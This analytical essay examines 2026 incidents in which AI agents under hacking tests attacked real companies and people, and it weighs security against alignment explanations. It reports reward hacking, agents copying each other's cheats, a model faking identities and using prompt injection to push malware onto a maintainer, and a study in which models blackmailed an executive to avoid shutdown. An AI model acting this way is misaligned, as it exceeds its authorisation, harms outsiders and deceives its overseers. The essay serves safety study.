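In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", mainly because of what it had told the models. It had told them that they had no internet access, and had instructed them to attack by giving them a capture-the-flag exercise. A model in that position could "arguably reasonably" mistake a real company's website for part of the exercise, especially as designers of such exercises often add realistic details.

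Anthropic gave several other reasons. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape their sandbox, but the Claude models used a connection that people had left open. They got into the outside systems by basic methods, worked on the assigned flag throughout and showed no sign of pursuing a goal of their own. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the behaviour. The most recent of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real.

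Anthropic also said that people could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs during the tests or read more of the transcripts afterwards. It thought that Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

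The main reason explains why a model that believed it was in a simulation would attack, but not why Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on, assuming the company must be part of the exercise. The point about the newest model also fits poorly with an argument for operational failure, because if the models' own conduct had little to do with the outcome, it would hardly matter which of them stopped.

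The diagnosis relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and Anthropic withdrew that part in September after running experiments. An operational failure is also a more comfortable finding for a company that sells the model. But Anthropic did not use the finding to blame its contractor, and said it would approach the repairs as though it alone had been responsible.

### Meta and Google

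On 6 August, Meta disclosed a case closely resembling the Opus 4.7 one, involving a model that The Next Web (2026) identifies as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta said that it had told the model to hack a fictitious company, and that the model instead broke into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta, too, said that Irregular had wrongly left internet access open. Two companies' models made the same mistake about a name, which suggests that the design of the exercise contributed substantially to the error.

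The Next Web concludes that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases are "one story about a single point of failure" in how companies test their models. Sheera Frenkel's New York Times article *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* similarly attributes all three companies' breaches to an error by Irregular. This explanation fits the Anthropic and Meta cases but not the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in OpenAI's own package store.

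Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Frenkel that the company's error caused the initial problem and that the models then made it worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. He has also written that the models did what the tests required. Both statements can be true because the tests required a result but did not specify how to achieve it. Irregular says it has fixed the misconfiguration and is developing new standards for testing.

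In September, Google confirmed three intrusions by its Gemini models, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. In one, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google said the model ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that it was inside a real company. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Google had known since July. The company said it had not considered the cases worth disclosing, because the model had caused no harm and stopped.

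Google's cases support the security-failure view in part, because they make the accident look common. At least three companies had models that left a hacking test and entered someone else's system by means as simple as guessing a password. Google's own Chrome team described its careful isolation to WIRED, so knowing the right practice evidently does not ensure that everyone in a large organisation follows it. But the cases also suggest that the outcome depends on the model. If Google's account is accurate, its model stopped in all three cases, while Opus 4.7 did not stop in any of its four runs, even after recognising that the company was real.

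### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long known that a program can do harm with access it legitimately has. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. Customers of a commercial computing service could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could choose a file for its debugging notes. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the service let it write there, but the same folder held the billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

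The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. It ran with permissions from both the service and the customer, with no way to distinguish which permission was being used for which job. Hardy proposed attaching each permission to the request it was meant for. The compiler would then have written debugging notes only where the customer was allowed to write.

The idea also applies to AI agents. An agent may hold the login details for its user's email and also read messages from strangers. If a stranger hides an instruction in a message and the agent obeys it, the agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The same remedy applies, because an agent that can read email but has no permission to send it can do much less for the stranger.

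The incidents of 2026 do not match this pattern. No outsider tricked the agents, and they did not misuse legitimate authority, because nobody had given them any over the systems they entered. Anthropic and Irregular had mistakenly given them an internet connection, which let them reach other people's machines but did not give them permission to log in with a guessed or leaked password.

A defender of the analogy could argue that Anthropic itself confused Claude by telling it that there was no internet. This argument has some merit, because a false statement in a prompt can mislead an agent whoever writes it. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". But Hardy's compiler could not have noticed that anything was wrong with the file name, whereas the Claude models came across signs that the systems were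 real and, in most of the runs, wrote about those signs before carrying on.

The analogy works better for some of the programs that the agents attacked. The gym's booking software had authority over every reservation, and it cancelled one at the request of an agent whose user had no right to that reservation. The security company's scanner had its own credentials, and it ran a stranger's code, which obtained them. Both are ordinary weaknesses, so the security-failure view is right about these programs, even if it is wrong about the agents.

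### What a misconfiguration can explain

The open connection explains how the Claude models reached other people's systems. The security-failure view can explain what they did there only if any model would have done the same, and the incidents suggest that models differ. With the same kind of opening, one model attacked a company it had identified as real, one published malware and continued until its time ran out, and one backed away.

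This is weak evidence by itself. The incidents involved only seven runs, in which the models were doing different exercises that had gone wrong in different ways, and Anthropic warns that they were not a controlled comparison. The 141,006 runs in the first search can't be used to calculate a rate either, because that figure counts runs in which Claude could have got online, not runs in which somebody had left a connection open. Anthropic later made a fairer comparison by restarting nine models from the same point in the Mythos 5 transcript. The rate at which they held back on the next turn ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the model. A network fault cannot explain that spread, because every model faced the same one.

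This result is compatible with Zenla's version of the view, because someone who treats every model as untrusted does not need all models to behave alike. It makes sense to rely first on closing the network connection, because an engineer can confirm that it is closed, while nobody can yet confirm that a model will always stop at the right moment. The record from tests of hacking skill supports this approach, since Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

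Isolation helps less when an agent is meant to have access. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the test that ended with unsanctioned actions against real people. The gym agent could not have booked a class without access to the booking system. In such cases people can narrow an agent's permissions but not remove them, so much of the risk depends on how the agent uses the ones it has.

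Anthropic's advice to its testing partners addresses both problems. Much of it is standard security practice, such as isolating the sandbox, verifying the isolation before each test and monitoring the run live. But Anthropic also tells partners to confirm that every challenge can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. That advice makes sense only if the agent's own tendencies are part of the risk, since a conventional program would just report an error if its target were offline.

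The same incident can therefore involve both operational and alignment failures. A closed connection would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, and so would a model that checked whether it had permission to attack. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as an operational security failure and two alignment issues.

The security-failure view is more convincing about who must answer for the harm. Ciaran Martin told Scientific American that agents are "created by humans and they're tasked by humans", so people have to take responsibility for them. That doesn't settle which people are responsible, because Irregular built the exercises, Anthropic wrote the prompts, and neither checked that the connection was closed.

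The January incident involved both kinds of failure in one run. The model tried to give up eight times, but Anthropic's faulty command prevented it. The fault did not force the model to break into a stranger's machine, however. It could have kept failing at the exercise until its allowance ran out.

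## The view that this is a known alignment failure

On the alignment view, the problem starts with how developers train models to score well. A model that kept failing at an impossible exercise would have harmed nobody, but it would also have scored zero. Training teaches models to reach a result, sometimes in ways nobody intended, and the habit carries over to situations where reaching the result means getting into somebody else's computer. The models' ability to hack is new, but researchers had described the habit for years before 2026.

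The two companies with the best-documented incidents largely agree with this view. OpenAI calls reward hacking "a long-standing problem for the AI research community" and says that all current leading language models do it. In September, Anthropic attributed its incidents to two faults that it had already reported in milder forms. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. The other is recklessness, in which a model is willing to keep trying to finish a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic concluded that the incidents do not represent "a new kind of misalignment".

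### How training rewards cheating

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can only score what it can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and this may differ from what the developers wanted.

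Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task that, because of a mistake in the set-up, it cannot solve as intended. (These numbers are invented.) In 20 attempts the model cheats without the grader noticing, and scores 1. All the others score 0, so the average is 0.02. A common training method compares each attempt with that average:

| What the model did | Attempts | Score | Difference from average |
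|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated, and the grader missed it | 20 | 1 | +0.98 |
| Kept trying honestly | 900 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Stopped and reported that the task was impossible | 80 | 0 | −0.02 |

The adjustment makes cheating more likely and everything else slightly less likely. If the share of attempts that involve cheating rises from 2% to 4%, the next 1,000 attempts will contain about 40 cheats to learn from instead of 20. A correct report that the task is impossible gets no more credit than a failed attempt.

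The 20 cheats make up all of the attempts that training strengthens on the impossible task, but they would make up only about 4% on a solvable task where 500 other attempts reached the solution honestly.

Penalising cheating can end up favouring the cheats that the grader misses, because the penalty applies only to those it catches. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues made a monitor of the agents' written reasoning part of the reward. Under heavy training, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

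Rewards exist only in training, however. OpenAI's July runs were tests, which do not change the model, so the agents would have received no reward for passing. The alignment view therefore holds only if training leaves habits that persist without the reward, and there is some evidence that it does. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning could make a model pursue a displayed payoff, such as a balance or a score. The model did so in kinds of task it had not trained on, and did worse at the task itself as a result. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

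### Early cases

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, describes an early example in which a claw had to grab a ball. The people judging it watched through a camera, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it had grabbed the ball. Training preserved this behavior because it scored well, not because the claw was trying to fool anybody in the ordinary sense.

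METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documented the same problem in leading language models a year before the break-ins. For one set of tasks, METR's staff started with the runs in which OpenAI's o3 model had scored suspiciously well. When they found cheating on a task, they read every run of that task and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed. A developer who looks only at high scores will therefore underestimate how often a model tries to cheat.

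More cases followed in early 2026. According to MIRI, METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one test, sometimes through elaborate efforts to steal the marking scheme. In March, Anthropic reported that the same model had sometimes worked out which test it was taking during a web research test and looked for the answers online. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a company to look for similar material.

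In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) warned that Mythos Preview could "employ concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success". It added that the model's skill at hacking made it better at getting round restrictions. Anthropic still judged the overall risk very low, but it was mainly considering harms such as a model undermining safety research, which are much larger than a break-in at another company.

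### OpenAI's training records

After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written in millions of past runs and found that cheating had risen over the training runs that produced the models involved. Most of the cheating was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project's code. But one agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got into the place where OpenAI stored the original and submitted a copy. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced this behavior.

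Agents also learned to probe their surroundings, especially when a tool they expected was missing or broken. One agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to do this. The agent found that it could give itself administrator rights and used them to change the time, which also earned it a reward. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks, but at the scale of its training it cannot ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

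OpenAI wants models that can work for a long time without giving up, and these models rarely gave up on a hacking task. The longer they worked, the more they turned to forbidden methods. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing on data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working together is useful.

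These records are the most direct evidence for the mechanism, because they contain both the rewards and the rise in cheating. They do not quite prove that the rewards caused the rise, because models also become more capable during training. A model near the end of a run might find more ways round an obstacle even if it were no more inclined to look for them. The records also come from OpenAI itself, and the METR and Redwood investigators had no access to that period.

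OpenAI describes the July attack as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But it also says that it can't keep every impossible task out of training and that it makes its models persistent on purpose, so only the messages look rare.

### Anthropic's search for a cause

Anthropic looked for the origin of biased reasoning, and its findings fit the simple mechanism less well. It built 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to explain away a rule or a warning sign. It ran each scenario five times per model and had another model score the reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Most older Claude models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Mythos Preview had averaged about 2.4 before Mythos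 5 came out, so scores did not fall steadily.

Anthropic also searched its training runs for biased reasoning and found mild cases in about 2% to 4% of episodes in the five models it compared. The most common form in Mythos 5 was deciding that the tests would not check something. The rate of biased reasoning fell during training in two models and stayed roughly flat in the other three. It should have risen if rewards had been strengthening this reasoning. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

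In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or program it was using was fake. It was right, because the training used imitation websites. These episodes were concentrated in a group of tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model tried, for example, to guess passwords and reset other accounts. Anthropic suspects that training mostly in simulations may make its models more likely to assume, when unsure, that they are in one.

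The other clue is that Anthropic left out some training tasks it had built. These few tasks were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure, which reverses the incentive in the invented example. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it, a decision it now calls a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this type averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the chosen version. So even on the alignment view, an ordinary product decision is part of the explanation.

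A separate experiment tested directly whether learning to cheat leads to attacks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained an Anthropic model on 80 real training environments that they knew allowed cheating. Before this extra training, the model had made no unauthorised attacks in the researchers' simulations. Anthropic reports that afterwards it attacked in 38% of runs in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, while eight of the company's other models never did. It attacked outside systems even when it had described them as real, but behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy.

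This is strong evidence that learning to cheat can make a model willing to attack. It is weaker evidence that this happened in the incidents, because Qi and colleagues chose environments they knew were hackable. Anthropic's normal mix of training environments also had faults, but not on that scale. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. Anthropic believes that cheating in training contributed to its incidents but was not the only cause. Qi and colleagues call such cheating a "plausible risk factor", which seems about right.

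In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat at coding also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the idea with their own training runs in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effect.

### The chess robot

An older argument for expecting this behaviour does not depend on cheating. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, including resources and their own protection. His example, in the text of a talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), was a robot built to play chess. Without careful design, he said, it would resist being turned off, steal resources and "try to break into other machines and copy itself". More computing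 power would help the robot win at chess, and it could not win if it were switched off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a general form in 2012, now known as instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals help achieve a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) connected this with reinforcement learning. They argued that future systems trained like the models of 2022 could learn to deceive for higher reward and to seek power in pursuit of their goals.

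Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program cannot do what Omohundro feared. Its designers define the set of moves it searches through, which does not include breaking into a computer, and its goal has no meaning outside that set. This is a good objection to the chess example, but it does not apply to an agent with a command line, which can do most of what a person can do at a keyboard.

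OpenAI's findings support part of the theory, in that agents sought access as a means to something else. One agent gave itself administrator rights to change the time on a post, and others collected Hugging Face credentials to learn how their test was marked. But there is little sign of self-protection. In Anthropic's January incident, the model tried eight times to end its own run. Qi and colleagues looked for self-preservation in the model they had trained to cheat and found none.

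Omohundro's prediction that almost all systems would protect their own measures of success from corruption also fits the case poorly, because OpenAI's agents spent days trying to corrupt the scorer. The theory may be able to accommodate this, since the scorer belonged to OpenAI and the agents were pursuing the result it gave. Even so, reward hacking explains the attack more simply than a general drive for power does.

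### Cheating that spreads between agents

Both explanations treat misconduct as something a single model brings to a task. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents also pick it up from each other. Each agent got a programming problem with a visible test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce that wrong answer.

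In most experiments, agents could read a record of code that their teammates had submitted, usually with a label of accepted or rejected. What they saw there made a large difference. The figures below come from several experiments on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
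| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Some agents cheated without an example to follow. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated.

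Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Submissions were not labelled as passed or failed. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, the rate in the later round was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams that received a warning, 82% of agents cheated when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

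Vaid's main explanation is that agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat, and some said so in their reasoning. They could also find a method that worked in the record, which would explain why many copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. Nobody had retrained the model in either case. A developer who tested the model on its own would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, and could then have put it in a team where nearly every agent cheated.

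The effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more readily than an OpenAI model. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and cheating on a coding problem does not harm outsiders.

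The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a loophole that no one had planted. It could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

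OpenAI's agents also cited each other's behaviour when they joined the attack on Hugging Face. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually receptive. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem by controlling what each agent sees. Their results make it more likely that the board led some agents to join the attack, but don't show how many.

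### An old cause and a new hazard

The alignment view explains well why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It explains the behaviour of Anthropic's models less fully, because the company recognised the faults but could not identify their cause. In both cases, the risk could be new even if the cause is old. A claw that only appears to hold a ball wastes some of its developers' time, but similar behaviour in a model that can find unknown software flaws let agents into a company's production servers. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it says the incidents "changed our view of how severe the consequences" of known failures can be.

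Knowing about the failure in general did not help the companies predict it. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's scope. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat was also very hard to identify as misaligned with the usual behavioural tests.

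Calling this a known failure can also imply that the fix is known. Anthropic believes that current training methods can probably fix the specific faults in its incidents, and the newer models do behave better. In a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so those rates are probably higher than they would be elsewhere. Still, Anthropic has not solved the problem, because the newer models took such actions in about a third of runs.

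Treating the behaviour as an alignment failure does add a defence that conventional security lacks, which is repairing broken training tasks and rewarding models for giving up when they should. Only developers can do this.

The long history of the problem also makes it harder for developers to say they could not have foreseen the harm. By July, researchers had published many examples of models looking for another way when they could not do a task as intended. ExploitGym had already said that some of its tasks might be impossible.

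## Deceiving people without being told to

Models that learn to cheat in training mostly learn to fool programs, such as graders and automated tests. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to fool people while acting as an agent in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI says nobody had told the agent to deceive, and that the institute had never before seen a model use social engineering against real people.

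Faulty software often harms people, for example by losing their records or letting a thief in, but it does not look up who they are and make up a story to suit them. The incident is therefore a harder case for the security-failure view than an internet connection that somebody forgot to close.

### What AISI was testing

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 122 runs across seven models, each agent had to find a flag hidden inside a range.

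AISI gave the agents internet access, partly to let them download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it. As usual, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

The instructions did not tell the agents to keep their attacks off the open internet or to leave people alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The instructions did encourage persistence. A reader's comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's technical report: "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

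### The false identities

In the most serious run, the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, for words connected with the test. It found an unrelated public project and apparently mistook it for part of the test. It then planned a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that the real target trusts.

The agent researched the project's maintainers, opened an account and proposed a change to the code, presented as a fix for a crash. It then endorsed the change from a second account, posing as another person. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names and sent files through an online transfer service. Some of these messages contained harmful code, while others were meant only to persuade. According to the reader on Schneier's blog, one message to a Danish-speaking maintainer ended with a sign-off in Danish.

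The agent also tried to deceive programmers' AI assistants by hiding instructions where the assistants might read and obey them, a technique called prompt injection.

A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. A GitHub user then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent replied that its change didn't download or run anything. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent also said the malicious content was included by accident, which contradicts its first reply, and rewrote the history of its code to remove the evidence.

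The agent then used the second account to say that it had reviewed the code and seen no malware. According to a summary of its reasoning in a diagram that Willison describes, it planned to post this a few minutes after its own rebuttal, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. The maintainer still refused the change, and the agent considered starting again under a new identity.

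On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. The timeline of the worst run covers about 34 hours. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though the maintainers and the people who examined the code presumably lost some time. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The deception did not help the agents either. According to the reader's summary, Mythos 5 found no flag in any run where it took unsanctioned actions.

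Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record reports that the smaller model once stopped and wrote that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. AISI took this as evidence that the reasoning was deceptive. The refusal suggests that another model could recognise the plan as objectionable, but it is weak evidence about whether Mythos 5 thought it was lying to real people. AISI could not establish that in August and later replayed the run to investigate.

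### Ten runs out of 122

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Its figures, together with the nine Mythos 5 runs reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), give these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
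| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These rates cover all unsanctioned actions, only some of which were deceptive. The reader on Schneier's blog attributes seven of the 19 actions to the single run with the false identities.

The lack of cases among the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer, because they had only about nine runs each on average. A model that overstepped in 21% of runs would still have about a one in eight chance of not overstepping in nine runs. If all five models had GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, there would be a 28% chance of seeing no cases in their 44 runs.

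Those calculations assume that the runs were independent, but some were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The Record describes an agent that wrote rules for other agents, asking them to share solutions and not to use up a shared allowance of requests. In the most serious run, the agent left a fake automated message to tell the next agent that its malicious change had been approved.

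A later agent could therefore start with accounts an earlier agent had created and a suggestion for how to use them. So the nine Mythos 5 runs may contain fewer than nine independent decisions to target outsiders. OpenAI's agents had influenced each other in a similar way through their message board earlier that month.

According to the reader's summary, AISI also mistakenly gave some runs on the harder range instructions written for the other one, which led the agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, which fits what happened at OpenAI. A fair comparison between models would have to separate the runs with the wrong instructions from the rest.

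However, in some runs agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistake does not explain all of them.

### A hundred simulated challenges

AISI later ran a more controlled comparison, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge named an in-scope target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers recorded how far each model went towards attacking someone unrelated to the challenge, such as an open-source maintainer. The last stage was trying to deliver malicious code.

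| Model | Runs that reached the last stage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out here, as it did in July, but six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least once. These figures measure the whole attack, since a model could send malicious code without first trying to influence a human reviewer.

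The zeros have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 held back, it usually cited a practical obstacle. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also mostly cited obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 more often reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Those reasons are more reassuring because they would still apply if the attack became easier.

The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the fall from 60% reflects better alignment rather than better guesses about the test's purpose. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

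### Nobody had forbidden it

Schneier read AISI's prompt and concluded that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes in them, as a genie does when it grants a wish to the letter. Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without restricting their network access. Given the unrestricted access and the missing classifiers, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

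Both criticisms are partly fair. AISI has accepted that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and it now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. It has also said it will monitor tests in real time and check that tasks are solvable.

But the open connection cannot be the whole explanation, because agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. It also does not explain why the agent tried to gain access through people, since an agent with free access to the internet could have kept looking for software flaws.

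The loophole argument is similarly incomplete. AISI's instructions did not rule out social engineering, but the maintainers had not agreed to take part, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. A human tester with the same instructions would be expected to know that strangers were off limits. In the simulated challenges, the models had a named target, but most still attacked outsiders some of the time.

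In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident underscored "the need for a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. In October, Anthropic published its own investigation of what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

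Anthropic had produced something similar in the laboratory a year earlier. *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers in invented office settings. In the best-known experiment, the model managed a fictional company's email and had the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was going to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Nobody suggested that the model use this information.

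Many models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to use employees' personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

Critics found the scenario contrived, with some reason. The emails put the threat and the secret close together, and Anthropic had deliberately removed most other ways for the model to protect its goal. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

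Another objection was that the models were playing a part in an obvious story. Anthropic checked this by sorting runs by what Claude Opus 4 wrote about its situation. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This makes play-acting a less convincing explanation, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what determines its behavior.

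Anthropic says the Claude models it has released since autumn 2025 rarely or never blackmail anyone in this test. That is real progress, but the scenario is now famous and a new model may recognise it. Mythos 5, a 2026 model, also deceived a maintainer despite the progress on blackmail.

The UK incident is more relevant to security than the blackmail experiment. In the experiment, the model faced a shutdown and was given a damaging secret. At AISI, nobody threatened the agent, and it found the people and invented the identities itself to finish a hacking exercise. If deception required a threat to the model, a company could avoid most of the risk by not creating one, but it is much harder to avoid giving agents difficult tasks.

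### The email that OpenAI's agents decided not to send

The attack on Hugging Face earlier in July includes a counterexample. One of OpenAI's agents found login details for an email account on a server the group had broken into. It was trying to view a private dataset and considered writing to the owner to explain politely and ask for access. It then hesitated, reasoning that "Direct emailing real researcher could be seen social engineering."

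The agent posted the question on the message board and asked the other agents to consent or veto. Another agent considered the ethics of the plan. Wijk and colleagues describe this as a case where ethical constraints stopped the agents from pursuing social engineering.

The email would have been mild compared with what Mythos 5 sent two weeks later. Yet these agents belonged to a group that was using stolen credentials to attack a company's servers, and they knew the attack was outside their task. They apparently treated writing to a person as more serious than breaking into a machine. This may be because their training included many more examples of refusing to manipulate people than of leaving a server alone, but nobody has tested that explanation.

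The episode shows that a persistent agent with a blocked task does not always turn to deception, even when it has the means. But it is only one episode, and the investigation relied heavily on AI systems to read the records. It also involved another company's models, so it cannot show what would have stopped Mythos 5.

OpenAI's agents were dishonest in other respects. At least 20% in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents always meant to fool the automated scorer, never a human reader. This fits what AISI said was new about its own incident. According to The Record, AISI said that neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic incidents had involved deception directed at humans.

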